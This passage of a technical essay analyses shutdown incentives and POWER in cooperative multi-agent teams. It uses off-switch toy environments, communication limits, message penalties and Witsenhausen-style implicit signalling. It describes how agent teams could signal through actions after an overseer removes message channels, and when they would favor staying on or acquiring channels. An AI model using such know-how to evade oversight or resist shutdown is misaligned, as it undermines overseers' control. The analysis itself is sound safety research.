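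The symmetry check is easiest when each agent can do the relabeling by itself. In the tiger problem, suppose we swap "left" and "right" in the tiger's position, in what each agent hears, and in which door each agent opens. The probabilities stay the same, and each agent can mirror its policy using only its own labels. Every attainable lottery therefore has an attainable mirror image.

A central controller could apply a relabeling to its policies that reverses agent 1's doors only when agent 2 hears a noise on the left. Agent 1 could not apply it, because it doesn't know what agent 2 heard. A symmetry of the controller's problem is therefore not necessarily a symmetry of the team's.

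### Four environments with an off switch

Suppose two robots share a goal and face three possible final outcomes: Off, X and Y. Each outcome's utility is an independent, uniformly random number between 0 and 1. The following environments differ only in what the robots can do and what they know.

In this case, robot 1 can press the off switch or take the team to either room without help. The team can therefore bring about Off, X or Y with certainty, as a lone robot could, so staying on is best for 2/3 of goals. Robot 2 may see things that robot 1 doesn't, but the team doesn't need that information to reach any of the three outcomes.

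**A lamp and a radio.** Robot 1 can press the switch. If it doesn't, a lamp that only robot 1 can see turns red or blue with equal probability, and robot 2 has to pull a red or a blue lever. The team ends up in X if the lever matches the lamp and in Y if it doesn't. (The lamp lights up only after robot 1 has left the switch alone. Otherwise, leaving it alone could tell robot 2 something about the color.)

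Robot 1 can radio the color to robot 2, so the team can reach either room with certainty. The team can also ignore the lamp and reach X or Y with equal probability. This lottery is worth the average of the two rooms, which is never more than the better room is worth, so we can leave it out when looking for the best option. Staying on is again best for 2/3 of goals.

With a lamp and no radio, Robot 2 has to pull a lever without knowing the color. Whichever lever it pulls, the team gets X half the time and Y half the time. The attainable set contains only this coin toss and Off. No relabeling turns a certain outcome into a coin toss, so the copy condition fails.

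With random utilities, the average of X and Y is as likely to exceed the utility of Off as to fall below it, so staying on is best for half of goals. The fraction varies between individual orbits. If the utilities are 10, 4 and 0, staying on is worth 2, 5 or 7, depending on whether Off has the 10, the 4 or the 0, so it is best for four of the six permutations. If the utilities are 10, 6 and 0, staying on is worth 3, 5 or 8, which beats Off for only two of the six. Staying on is best for most permutations only when the middle utility is below the midpoint of the other two.

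A "most goals" result has to hold in every orbit, so no such result holds in this environment in either direction. Tarsney proved in general that some options cannot be ranked by power in a way that would predict an agent's choice, and this environment is a simple example.

This time robot 2 can take the team to X or Y by itself, but shutting down requires pressing whichever of two off buttons, red or blue, matches the color of a lamp. The lamp is on from the start, but only robot 1 can see it, and the robots cannot communicate. Pressing the wrong button takes the team to X.

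An attempt to shut down therefore leads to Off or X with equal probability. It is the best option only if Off is worth more than X and the average of Off and X is worth more than Y. Each condition holds for half of all goals. The conditions are independent, since swapping the utilities of Off and X reverses the first without affecting the second. So trying to shut down is best for 1/4 of goals, and staying on is best for 3/4.

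| Environment | What the team can bring about | Random goals that favor staying on | Permutations of 10, 4, 0 | Permutations of 10, 6, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either room without help | Off, X or Y | 2/3 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Lamp and radio | Off, X, Y, or a coin toss between X and Y | 2/3 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Lamp, no radio | Off, or a coin toss between X and Y | 1/2 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Locked switch, no radio | X, Y, or a coin toss between Off and X | 3/4 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

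The tendency to stay on still holds in the last environment, even though no sure outcome is a copy of the coin toss. If attempting to shut down is best for some goal, Off must have higher utility than X under that goal. After we swap the two utilities, X is worth more than the attempt. The team's choice is therefore retargetable, which is enough for the 2022 theorems to apply.

Giving these robots a radio would lower the share of goals for which staying on is optimal from 3/4 back to 2/3, because robot 1 could tell robot 2 which button works. The radio has a larger effect on how often an optimal team ends up off, raising it from an average of 1/8 of goals to 1/3, because only half of the attempts to turn off succeed without it.

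Limited communication makes shutdown more attractive when the team must share information to benefit from staying on, but less attractive when it must share information to shut down. An overseer who restricts communication should therefore make sure that any one agent can shut the team down on its own.

### More rooms and finer goals

Not having a radio matters more when there are more rooms. Suppose the lamp has 99 colors and there are 99 levers. Each combination of color and lever leads to one of 99 rooms, and robot 2 can choose any room if it knows the color. With a radio, staying on is best for 99% of random goals. Without one, robot 2 gets a random room whichever lever it pulls, and staying on is still best for only half of random goals.

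Whether a team without a radio should stay on depends heavily on the kind of goal it has. If only one of the 100 outcomes has any value, the team should stay on in 99 of the 100 possible cases, because Off is worthless unless it is the valuable outcome. If one outcome is a disaster and the rest are equally good, the team should shut down in 99 of the 100 cases, because staying on risks the disaster. With a radio, the team could stay on and avoid the disaster, so it would no longer have a reason to shut down.

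As with a single agent, the results also depend on what counts as an outcome. Suppose that in the two-color lamp environment a goal can depend on the lamp's color as well as the room, which gives five outcomes (Off, red-X, red-Y, blue-X and blue-Y). Without a radio, robot 2 still knows nothing about the lamp, but its choice of lever now matters. The red lever gives a coin toss between red-X and blue-Y, and the blue lever gives one between blue-X and red-Y. Staying on is then best for 37/60 of random goals, or about 62%, instead of 50%. With a radio, the share is 2/3 whether or not goals can depend on color. Thorstad's objection to counting states therefore also applies to the measured effect of communication.

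### A human and an assistant as a team

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that information can also have opposite effects on shutdown when the goal stays the same. It models a team of a human and an AI assistant with the same payoff. The assistant can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the human choose between the first two. Each may know things that the other doesn't.

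In one example, the assistant has code meant to delete files. Only the assistant knows whether the code is type A or type B, and only the human knows the operating system version. All six combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has the following payoffs.

| Operating system | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

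If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the assistant to wait every time and for the human to approve the code only on version 2.0, which gives an expected payoff of 1. If the human can see the full number, the best expected payoff rises to 4/3, but the assistant defers less, because it now runs type A code without asking. It waits only with type B code, so the human can infer the type from the wait and stops the code on version 1.0.

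Garber and colleagues prove that extra information or messages never lower the best expected payoff. They also construct games in which adding one message to those the assistant can send changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting. They explain that new information gives the pair new sets of situations in which to act, and that the best of these sets may require more waiting or less. The radio similarly changed what the team of robots could bring about.

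Their model has only one step, and it assumes that the human is rational and that the assistant can consult them without penalty. If the human knows everything the assistant knows, there is an optimal plan in which the assistant always waits. The danger arises when each has information that the other lacks.

### Teams that miss the optimum

Finding the best joint policy can be extremely hard, but the tendency to stay on also holds for teams that don't find it, if they choose among all their attainable lotteries in a suitable way, such as by satisficing or Boltzmann choice. In the environment where robot 1 can reach either room without help, every relabeling of the three outcomes leaves the attainable set unchanged, so Theorem A.13 covers both kinds of team. In each orbit, at least twice as many goals favor staying on as favor Off.

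The lamp and radio need a separate argument because the coin toss between the rooms breaks the symmetry, as the faulty signal did for a single robot. A maximizer can ignore the coin toss, but a satisficer or a Boltzmann chooser may pick it. Theorem A.13 therefore doesn't apply, but Turner and Tadepalli's more general theorem on retargetable choices does. A Boltzmann chooser favors Off only if Off is worth more than either room. Swapping Off's utility with either room's makes that room, by itself, more likely than Off. The two swaps never produce the same goal, so the two-to-one result still holds. A satisficer favors Off only if Off is its only acceptable option, and the same swaps work.

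But choosing among lotteries differs from choosing among joint policies. With the radio, robot 1 can press the switch or not, and it has four rules for turning a color into one of two messages. Robot 2 has four rules for turning a message into a lever. Robot 1 presses the switch in 16 of the 32 joint policies. Of the rest, two always lead to X, two always lead to Y, and 12 produce the coin toss. The team would therefore stay on with probability 1/2 if it picked a joint policy at random, compared with 3/4 if it picked a lottery at random.

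This can reverse the tendency if the team optimizes only weakly. Suppose the utilities are 0.1, 0.06 and 0, and the team makes a Boltzmann choice with probabilities proportional to $e^u$. The team favors staying on for all six permutations of the utilities if it chooses among the four lotteries, but favors Off for four of the six if it chooses among the 32 joint policies. Training methods search among policies, so the result for lotteries may not predict well how a badly trained team behaves.

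Agents that improve their policies one at a time cause a different problem. Suppose each of two robots can either press a button or hold a handle. If both press, the outcome is Off. If both hold, it is X, and if one does each, it is Y. The team can bring about any of the three outcomes with certainty, so a central planner would avoid Off under four of the six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to the outcomes. Now suppose the robots take turns, and each changes its action only if that improves the outcome.

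| Off | X | Y | Best outcome | Result if both start by pressing | Result if both start by holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Off | Off | X |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Off | Off | Off |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | X | Off | X |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | X | X | X |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Y | Y | Y |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Y | Y | Y |

In the third row, two robots that start by pressing are stuck at Off, which is worth 5. They could get 10 if both switched to holding, but if only one switched, the team's utility would fall to 0. Off is therefore a person-by-person optimum.

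Theorem A.13 does not cover this procedure, because the procedure's choice depends on more than expected utilities. In both the third and fifth rows, Off is worth 5 and the other two outcomes are worth 10 and 0. Any rule based only on these numbers would choose Off equally often in both rows, but the robots that start by pressing end up at Off in one row and at Y in the other.

The starting point also matters. A pair of robots that starts by pressing stays on for three of the six goals, and a pair that starts by holding stays on for five. Swapping the utilities of Off and Y is still enough to redirect the first pair, so at least as many goals lead to staying on as lead to Off, but the two-to-one result no longer holds.

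In a more extreme version, the team stays on only if both robots hold. Two robots that start by pressing then never leave Off, whatever their goal, because neither can change the outcome alone. Their learning method is not retargetable, much like the one that never left the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. The team therefore accepts shutdown, but this protection is fragile. A planner that considers changing both actions together would find how to leave Off, and so might a robot that sometimes changes its action when doing so makes no difference.

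### The team's power and a member's power

For a team without a shared view of the world, the natural state from which to measure POWER is the occupancy state $\xi$. *On Convex Optimal Value Functions For POSGs* (2023) proves that nothing else in the planner's record helps predict the next public observation or the next occupancy state. For goals about final outcomes, we can define

$$\text{POWER}_{\text{team}}(\xi)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\pi}V_u(\pi;\xi)\Big],$$

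where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of goals and $\pi$ ranges over the joint policies for the remaining steps. For goals that also reward earlier states, we would subtract the current reward and rescale, as Turner and colleagues do for a single agent.

For any one goal, the team's optimal value is convex in the occupancy state, as Peralez and colleagues also prove. Team POWER is an average of such values, so it is convex too. Information that reaches every agent therefore can never lower the team's expected POWER. For example, after the robots have stayed on in the lamp environment without a radio, their POWER is 1/2, the average value of the coin toss. Announcing the color to both robots raises it to 2/3, because they can then choose the better room.

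| Environment | Team POWER at the start, with radio | Team POWER at the start, without radio | Goals that favor staying on, with and without radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 0.75 | 0.646 | 2/3 and 1/2 |
| Locked switch | 0.75 | 0.698 | 2/3 and 3/4 |

Losing the radio lowers the team's POWER in both environments, but it makes staying on less attractive in one and more attractive in the other. A less capable team is therefore not always easier to shut down. In the lamp environment without a radio, staying on also no longer leads to more POWER than pressing the switch, since both lead to a POWER of 1/2.

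A single member's power is a different quantity. In a 2021 essay on games with several players, written with Turner as mentor, Jacob Stavrianos defines a player's power as how well that player could do, on average over its possible goals, given the other players' strategies. For teams, this becomes

$$\text{POWER}_i(\pi_{-i})=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\pi_i}V_u(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\Big],$$

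where $\pi_{-i}$ is the other agents' fixed policies. It can never exceed the team's POWER, because the team can change all its policies together.

Team members do not divide a fixed total of power among themselves. Suppose robot 2 always pulls the lever whose color it hears over the radio. Robot 1 can then get Off by pressing the switch, X by reporting the true color and Y by lying, so its power is 0.75, as high as the team's. If robot 1 always stays on and reports the truth, robot 2 can choose only between the rooms, and its power is 2/3. If robot 1 always presses the switch, robot 2's power is 1/2, because it cannot affect the outcome. In the environment with buttons and handles, the team's POWER is 0.75, but each robot's power is only 2/3, whichever action its partner takes.

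Stavrianos suspects that if all players have identical rewards, their total power equals what it would be if each player could have everyone else do exactly what that player wanted. This is true if the players reach the team's best outcome for every goal, but not at every equilibrium. Suppose two robots start by pressing their buttons and then improve their actions one at a time, so that the partner's action now depends on the goal. Averaged over random goals, each robot's power at the resulting equilibrium is 17/24, or about 0.71, compared with 0.75 in the best case. The shortfall comes from goals for which both robots would have to switch together to reach the best outcome.

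High team POWER can also depend on one member. A faulty or hostile robot 1 could send an obedient robot 2 to the wrong room at any time. Li and Dennis argue in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* that training agents only on task reward can concentrate power this way, so that one agent's failure or hostility ruins the reward for all. They propose training that explicitly limits this concentration.

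Spreading abilities across the team would reduce that risk, but it would also make an off switch for one agent less effective. If robot 2 could do everything robot 1 does, switching off robot 1 would not change the team's attainable set. A team that cared only about the final outcome would then have no reason to resist the shutdown, but the shutdown would not stop the team from pursuing its goal.

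## What communication adds to a team's reach

In the lamp environment, the robots' POWER after staying on was 1/2 without a radio and 2/3 with one. Most real teams can communicate, but imperfectly. Their messages arrive late, contain errors, leave things out or reduce the team's reward. How far these limits keep a team below the centralized optimum depends on its goal and environment, but the direction of the effect follows from a general result.

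### Why more sharing never lowers the best score

Suppose a lamp turns red or blue with equal probability and keeps its color while robot 2 pulls a lever twice. Each pull that matches the lamp earns a reward of 1. Before the first pull, robot 1 reads the color once with a sensor that is right 90% of the time.

| What robot 2 learns | First pull | Second pull | Best expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
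| The lamp's true color | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Robot 1's reading, at once | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Robot 1's reading, one step late | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The centralized optimum is 1.8 rather than 2 because pooling observations cannot correct a faulty sensor. Reaching 2 would take a better sensor. Communication adds 0.8, the difference between the second row and the last, and a one-step delay halves that gain.

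*Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* proves that the same ordering holds in every finite-horizon Dec-POMDP:

$$V_{\text{no sharing}} \;\le\; V_{\text{one-step delay}} \;\le\; V_{\text{pooled}} \;\le\; V_{\text{state seen}}.$$

The proof covers delays of any length. If $V_k$ is the best value for a team whose messages take $k$ steps, then $V_{k+1}\le V_k$. Pooled observations are the case $k=0$. If messages take as long as the whole run, they arrive too late to affect any action, so the problem is an ordinary Dec-POMDP with no sharing.

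The reason is that a team with faster messages can always imitate a team with slower ones. Each agent stores what it hears and doesn't use it until the slower message would have arrived. In the algebra, this becomes a comparison between choosing a decision rule $d$ after hearing an observation $o$ and choosing it before:

$$\sum_o P(o)\,\max_d F(o,d)\;\ge\;\max_d \sum_o P(o)\,F(o,d),$$

where $F(o,d)$ is the expected reward from then on. For the first pull of the lever, the left side is 0.9 and the right side is 0.5. The inequality is true whatever numbers $F$ contains, so the ordering needs no condition on the reward function. It does require that the reward not depend on the messages themselves. A team whose goal includes keeping quiet could do worse if its agents had to share.

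Pynadath and Tambe (2011) prove in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* that if sending messages doesn't reduce the team's reward, no communication policy does better than reporting every observation truthfully, including staying silent or lying. An agent that receives all the observations can work out what message it would have received under any other policy and act on that instead.

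Many teams share information on a schedule. Mahajan and Mannan define periodic sharing, in which the agents exchange everything they know every $k$ steps, so the last exchange is never more than $k-1$ steps old. By the imitation argument, such a team can do at least as well as one whose messages always take $k-1$ steps to arrive.

### The POWER gap

The ordering holds for each goal separately, so it still holds after averaging over goals. Let $V_u(\xi)$ be the team's best value for goal $u$ from occupancy state $\xi$. Then

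$$\text{POWER}_{\text{pooled}}(\xi)-\text{POWER}_{\text{no sharing}}(\xi)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V_u^{\text{pooled}}(\xi)-V_u^{\text{no sharing}}(\xi)\big]\;\ge\;0.$$

The expression in brackets is the value of communication for one goal, so the gap in POWER is the average value of communication over goals drawn from any distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The original proof was meant to give planners upper bounds that speed up their search, but averaging over goals is enough to extend it to POWER.

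The gap depends on the team's state. In the lamp environment, it is 0 once the robots have shut down, since they can no longer use any information, and 1/6 after they have stayed on. At the start, before they have chosen, it is 5/48, or about 0.10, because some goals would make them press the switch anyway. The radio makes more goals favor staying on because communication adds more POWER to staying on than to shutting down. The ordering does not guarantee this pattern, which was reversed in the locked-switch environment.

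### Messages with errors

Now suppose that robot 1's message about the lamp gets through, but noise flips the color with probability $e$. We need only consider error rates up to 1/2, because robot 2 could reverse a message that was wrong more often than that. If $M$ is the utility of the better room and $m$ that of the worse one, staying on is worth

$$(1-e)M+e\,m.$$

For random utilities between 0 and 1, $M$ averages 2/3 and $m$ averages 1/3, so POWER after staying on is $2/3-e/3$. The fraction of random goals that favor staying on is also $2/3-e/3$, because the probability that Off's utility falls below any given value equals that value.

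| Error rate | Random goals that favor staying on | Permutations of 10, 6, 0 | Permutations of 10, 9.5, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 1% | 66.3% | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 10% | 63.3% | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| 25% | 58.3% | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

The average changes slowly as the error rate rises, but the "most goals" result fails for some orbit at any error rate above zero. With an error rate of 1%, for example, it fails for the orbit of utilities 10, 9.95 and 0, because staying on is worth at most 9.9 when Off is worth 9.95. This should not reassure an overseer much, because a slightly faulty radio hardly changes what the team would do for a typical goal, even though the theorem no longer applies.

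The team can also reduce errors by repeating the message, if it has time. If robot 1 sends the color three times and robot 2 goes with the majority, the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%, provided the errors are independent. Staying on is then best for 65.7% of random goals, up from 63.3%.

### Messages that leave things out

A reliable channel may carry only a few bits. In the environment with 99 rooms, the lamp has 99 colors, so robot 1 needs seven bits to report the color exactly. Without a radio, robot 2 gets a random room.

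Suppose robot 1 can send only one of $m$ messages. The robots agree in advance on a different lever for each message. Whatever the color is, those $m$ levers lead to $m$ different rooms, and robot 1 sends the message for the best room. The best of $m$ random utilities averages $m/(m+1)$. The team may do slightly better by choosing which levers to include, so these figures are lower bounds, except for the first and last, which are exact.

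| Bits per message | Different messages used | POWER after staying on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.89 |
| 7 | 99 | 0.99 |

Three bits of communication recover almost 80% of the POWER that the team loses without a radio. Robot 1 only has to tell robot 2 which lever to pull, without describing the lamp, and a short list of levers usually includes a good one.

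For narrower goals, a few bits can help much less or much more. If only one room has any value, three bits let the team reach it just 8% of the time, because the eight levers lead to only eight of the 99 rooms. If one room is a disaster and the others are equally good, a single bit removes the danger, and with it this team's reason to shut down, because two levers lead to two different rooms and at most one of them can be the disaster.

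A limit on bandwidth mainly restricts teams with very specific aims. It restricts a team much less when any of several outcomes would satisfy it, and staying switched on may be one way to reach those outcomes.

### Paying for a channel

If communication makes a team better at achieving many goals, getting a communication channel should be useful for those goals too. That could make it a convergent instrumental step, the term used in the power-seeking debate for something that helps with many final goals without being part of any of them.

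Suppose the two robots have stayed on in the original lamp environment and have no radio. Before the lamp lights, they can pay 0.1 for one. Without it, they get the average of the two rooms, and with it they get the better room. The gain is therefore half the distance between the two utilities:

$$\max(X,Y)-\frac{X+Y}{2}=\frac{|X-Y|}{2}.$$

Communicating at a penalty of 0.1 is worthwhile if the utilities differ by more than 0.2, which is true of 64% of random goals. For a penalty $c$ up to 1/2, the share of goals for which it is worthwhile is $(1-2c)^2$, which falls to half at a penalty of about 0.15 and to zero at 0.5.

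If the robots give up nothing to have the radio, we don't need to count the goals for which it is better. They can always ignore it, so having it is at least as good for every goal, and strictly better for every goal that ranks one room above the other. Tarsney's argument for survival had the same structure, since there too the larger attainable set contained the smaller one.

The 64% applies only to a team that is already running. At the start, the robots can also press the off switch. With the price at 0.1, the goals then divide as follows:

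| Best plan at the start | Share of random goals |
|---|---|
| Shut down | 41.5% |
| Stay on and buy the radio | 40.5% |
| Stay on without the radio | 18.0% |

So buying the radio is no longer the best plan for most goals. But the option to buy one still makes staying on best for more goals, now 58.5% compared with 50% when no radio is for sale. An overseer assessing a team's incentive to accept shutdown would have to count the communication channels the team could acquire later as well as those it already has.

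The tendency also depends on the agents having something useful to communicate. In the locked-switch environment, a radio helps only with goals for which Off is the best outcome, a third of the total. With the other two-thirds, the team has no reason to give up anything for a radio. If the team can't get a channel, the incentive has no effect on its behavior.

The radio does not help with goals under which rooms X and Y are equally good, even if both are much better than Off. Thorstad's objection to counting states applies here too, because the radio would not help with any goal if we counted the two rooms as one outcome.

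Whether the radio is worth having also depends on how much utility is at stake. If a team's utilities for the rooms lie between 0 and 0.1, the radio can add at most 0.05, so the team won't give up 0.1 for it.

Agents that learn one at a time may never learn to use a working radio, because useful communication depends on both the sender and the receiver. Suppose the robots can use the radio without penalty, but robot 1 always sends "red" and robot 2 ignores whatever it hears. If only robot 1 changes and starts reporting the true color, robot 2 still ignores it. If only robot 2 changes and starts to listen, it hears "red" every time, which tells it nothing about the true color. Neither robot can improve the result by itself, so not communicating is a person-by-person optimum.

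The instrumental argument therefore works best for a team that is already running, prefers some outcomes to others, has a member with information the others lack, and plans its agents' behavior jointly. Like the results about staying on, it concerns optimal plans for random goals, not trained teams.

### Signals without a radio

A problem Witsenhausen published in 1968 shows why agents may still be able to inform one another after an overseer removes every message channel.

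We can picture it as a cart on a rail. The cart starts at a random position $x_0$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, and two robots want to bring it to 0. Robot 1 sees the position exactly, but moving the cart is expensive for it. Robot 2 can move the cart for free, but its sensor has a random error with standard deviation 1. Robot 1 moves first, and the robots have no radio:

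$$x_1=x_0+u_1,\qquad y=x_1+v,\qquad x_2=x_1-u_2.$$

Here $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the robots' moves, $v$ is the sensor error, and $y$ is what robot 2 sees. The team's objective is to minimize the average of $0.04\,u_1^2+x_2^2$, which penalizes robot 1's effort and any remaining distance from 0.

In a problem of this kind, the best rule for a single controller that remembers everything is linear, meaning each move is a fixed multiple of the controller's estimate of the position. If both robots use linear rules here, the lowest possible penalty is 0.96. Robot 1 either does very little, so robot 2's sensor error remains, or incurs the penalty for moving the cart almost all the way itself.

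A different rule does much better. If the cart starts on the positive side, robot 1 moves it to exactly 5, and otherwise to exactly −5. This may well take the cart farther from 0, but robot 2 then knows that the cart is in one of only two positions, ten units apart. Its sensor can almost always tell them apart, so it can almost always move the cart exactly 5 units back to 0. The penalty for robot 1's effort averages 0.404, and the remaining error adds less than 0.0001. With a perfect radio that adds no penalty of its own, the total would be 0, so this rule closes more than half of the gap without any message.

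The cart's position has served as the message. *Implicit and explicit communication in decentralized control* (2010) calls this implicit communication and describes the problem as the smallest example of it. Each of robot 1's moves both changes the system and affects what robot 2 can learn. The paper also compares implicit communication with several designs that use an explicit channel. If both kinds carry the same penalties for effort and error, implicit communication can be better by an arbitrarily large factor. This result depends on particular assumptions about these penalties, and it doesn't mean that a radio is usually the worse choice. Researchers continue to work on the idea, for example in *The Control Plant as A Communication Channel* (2026).

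The control theorist John Doyle questioned whether Witsenhausen's 1968 problem matters in practice. As *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?* (2010) recounts, he argued that engineers can often just install a channel between the controllers, so the controllers don't need to signal through the system. But real channels are imperfect, and with an imperfect channel the best solution is still hard to find and signaling strategies are still useful. Doyle's objection has less force in AI oversight than in engineering, because he assumed a designer who wants the controllers to communicate and can give them a channel. If an overseer removes the channel, the team faces Witsenhausen's original problem again.

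Goldman and Zilberstein distinguish between direct communication, which uses messages, and indirect communication, in which one agent's action changes what another observes. Two robots might agree beforehand that if robot 1 sees robot 2 at location A, they will meet at one place, and otherwise at another. Agents can also coordinate on something they both see and neither controls, such as the weather, without telling each other anything. When the agents' combined observations reveal the state, Goldman and Zilberstein show that a problem with messages can be formally rewritten as one without them, by treating a message as an action that another agent can see. They add one bit to the state to mark the moments for communicating, when an agent's action is to display its observation to the other agent.

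Pynadath and Tambe use "no communication" for any team without explicit messages, but they note that ordinary actions may still work as signals. The decentralized optimum is the best value over all joint policies, including those that signal through actions, so it already includes the benefit of such signals. The gap between it and the centralized optimum is the value the team loses even when it makes the best use of these signals.

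That loss is the full 1/6 in the lamp environment only because the lamp lights up after robot 1's last visible choice. If the lamp lit up earlier and robot 2 could see whether robot 1 was standing on the left or the right, robot 1 could signal the color by where it stood. POWER after staying on would then be 2/3 again without any radio. The effect of removing a channel therefore depends on what each agent can observe of the others' effects on the world, which a list of message channels does not include.

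### When each message has a price

Pynadath and Tambe add messages to the team model. At each step, the agents first observe and send messages, then receive one another's messages and act. The team's reward is the sum of an action reward and a message reward, and the message reward is never positive. A message is therefore worth sending only if it improves what the agents do later. The penalty can represent bandwidth, the computation needed to compose the message, or the risk that a competitor learns something, as Goldman and Zilberstein note.

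A price per message connects the two ends of the value ordering. If $R(\pi)$ is the expected reward of joint policy $\pi$ from actions alone, and $N(\pi)$ is the expected number of messages it sends, the best value at price $c$ is

$$V(c)=\max_\pi\,\big[R(\pi)-c\,N(\pi)\big].$$

Let $V(c)$ be the team's best value when each message carries a penalty $c$. With no penalty, agents that can send their full observations reach the pooled optimum. They send nothing once the penalty is high enough, and $V(c)$ is then the value of a team with no sharing. The value of each joint policy is a straight line in $c$ that slopes down if the policy sends messages. $V(c)$ is the highest of these lines at each point, so its curve can only get flatter as $c$ rises. The first small penalty therefore lowers the team's best value by at least as much as any later increase of the same size, because the team responds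 to higher penalties by sending fewer messages.

A penalty for each message also differs from a penalty for having the channel, because silence carries no penalty and can convey information. In the lamp environment, the robots can agree that robot 1 will send a message only if the lamp is blue, so robot 2 can infer from silence that the lamp is red. They send a message only half the time, so a penalty of 0.1 per message subtracts 0.05 on average. Communicating is then worthwhile for 81% of random goals, compared with 64% when the 0.1 penalty is for the radio itself.

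Goldman and Zilberstein prove that if the agents' combined observations reveal the state, and every message reduces the team's reward by the same amount, the agents never need to send anything but their own latest observations. Instructions and promises cannot improve the team's best value, since each agent can work out what to do from the shared state. The result depends on the reductions being equal. If longer messages reduced the reward more, a robot might do better to send only one of its two coordinates, or its distance from a landmark.

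More communication is not always better when messages carry a penalty. Earlier theories of teamwork required agents to reach mutual belief at important moments and ignored this penalty. Pynadath and Tambe tested two such strategies in a simulated domain. One came from STEAM, a system that weighs the penalty for a message before sending it. They traced a case of excessive communication by STEAM, which earlier work had treated as an anomaly, to a general tendency to send unnecessary messages that appeared in a significant range of domains.

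### When choosing what to share is tractable

A team that can choose its messages is harder to plan for than one that follows a fixed reporting rule, because the planner has to work out the messages and the actions together. Liu and colleagues study teams whose agents first share some information under a fixed protocol at each step. The agents then choose what else to share, incur a penalty for sharing it, and act. The analysis requires the agents' combined observations to be reasonably informative about the state. It also requires that the planner can solve each single step efficiently once it knows the value of what follows, which is not possible in team problems in general.

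They show that several further conditions matter, because dropping any one of them can make the problem hard again:

| Condition | If it fails |
|---|---|
| An agent whose observations depend on another's actions also learns what the other knew | PSPACE-hard |
| The choice of what to share depends only on common information | NP-hard |
| The agents do not share or use actions that have no effect on the state | NP-hard |
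| Any one agent's teammates can together distinguish different beliefs about the state | PSPACE-hard |

The second condition prevents the robots from using silence as a signal. A message can contain private information, but the decision to send it cannot depend on private information. Robot 1 may report the color at every third step, for example, or whenever the shared record shows that robot 2 needs it. If robot 1 speaks only when the lamp is blue, the decision itself reveals the color, and the planner has to consider what every message and every silence would imply. The third condition rules out similar signaling through actions, since an action that has no other effect can still reveal to teammates what the agent saw if they learn which action it took.

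When all the conditions hold, what the agents can infer from their common information does not depend on the policies they followed earlier. The coordinator can then update its belief without considering every prescription it might have issued. This makes quasi-polynomial algorithms possible for several sharing protocols, including when the agents have to learn the environment by trial and error. A team that violates one of the conditions may still have a problem that is easy to solve.

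Liu and colleagues also tested their method on the two-door tiger problem and on a small grid. In every run the agents learned each other's information after a one-step delay, but they could share more of it immediately by sending messages, each of which reduced their reward. The table gives average rewards over ten steps, after these deductions.

| Immediate sharing | Tiger problem | Grid |
|---|---|---|
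| None | 3.31 | 0.73 |
| At a price of 0.1 | 3.37 | 0.73 |
| At a price of 0.05 | 3.51 | 0.90 |
| At a price of 0.01 | 3.69 | 1.03 |
| Everything, for free | 3.87 | 0.15 |

The tiger results follow the value ordering, and so do the grid results until the last row, where agents that received everything without a penalty did far worse than the rest. The value ordering means that the extra information cannot have lowered the best achievable reward. With a message penalty of 0.01, the grid agents earned 1.25 before subtracting the penalty, so a team with penalty-free sharing could have earned at least that much. Training therefore produced policies at least 1.1 points below the optimum. One likely reason is that agents with more information have more situations to learn about, although the experiment did not test this.

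## Numerical results from small models of teams and power

Liu and colleagues' grid agents scored well below the best they could have achieved. Other researchers have tested how close planners and learning methods come to the best joint policy on problems of similar size. Separate studies from 2021 to 2023 measured the power of individual agents that share an environment.

### Four standard problems

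Researchers compare planners on a shared collection of small team problems. Sinha and colleagues picked four, two small and two large. One is the box-pushing task. In another, two recycling robots each decide whether to collect small cans, collect large cans or return to a charging station. In a third, Mars rovers must visit sites and collect data with little communication.

The fourth is the two-door tiger problem. In its usual scoring, the team loses 2 points whenever both agents listen. It gains 20 if both open the treasure door and loses 50 if both open the tiger's door. If one agent opens a door while the other listens, the team gains 9 if it is the treasure door and loses 101 if it is the tiger's. After either agent opens a door, the tiger moves behind a random door and the agents continue.

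### Planning for one agent at a time

Peralez and colleagues proved that choosing the agents' rules one after another gives a plan no worse than choosing them together. Each choice also takes much less computation. At the third step of box pushing, a planner that chooses both robots' rules together must choose among about $1.3\times10^{30}$ pairs of rules. A planner that chooses one robot's rule at a time can use a linear estimate of the value of the rest of the plan to pick the best action for each history separately, which takes 100 comparisons per robot (25 histories times four actions).

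In the worst case, the computation needed for a planning step falls from doubly exponential to polynomial in the size of the occupancy state, which can itself grow exponentially. But the planner has more steps to work through, since ten steps for two agents become 20 choices.

Peralez and colleagues gave their sequential planner one hour on a single processor core and reported the best of three runs. They compared it with a similar planner that chooses all the rules together, and with two methods in which each agent learns separately. The table shows the scores over 100 steps. The last column comes from Sinha and colleagues' policy iteration on the same problems, with two memory states per agent.

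| Problem | Sequential planner | Simultaneous planner | Separate learners | Policy iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
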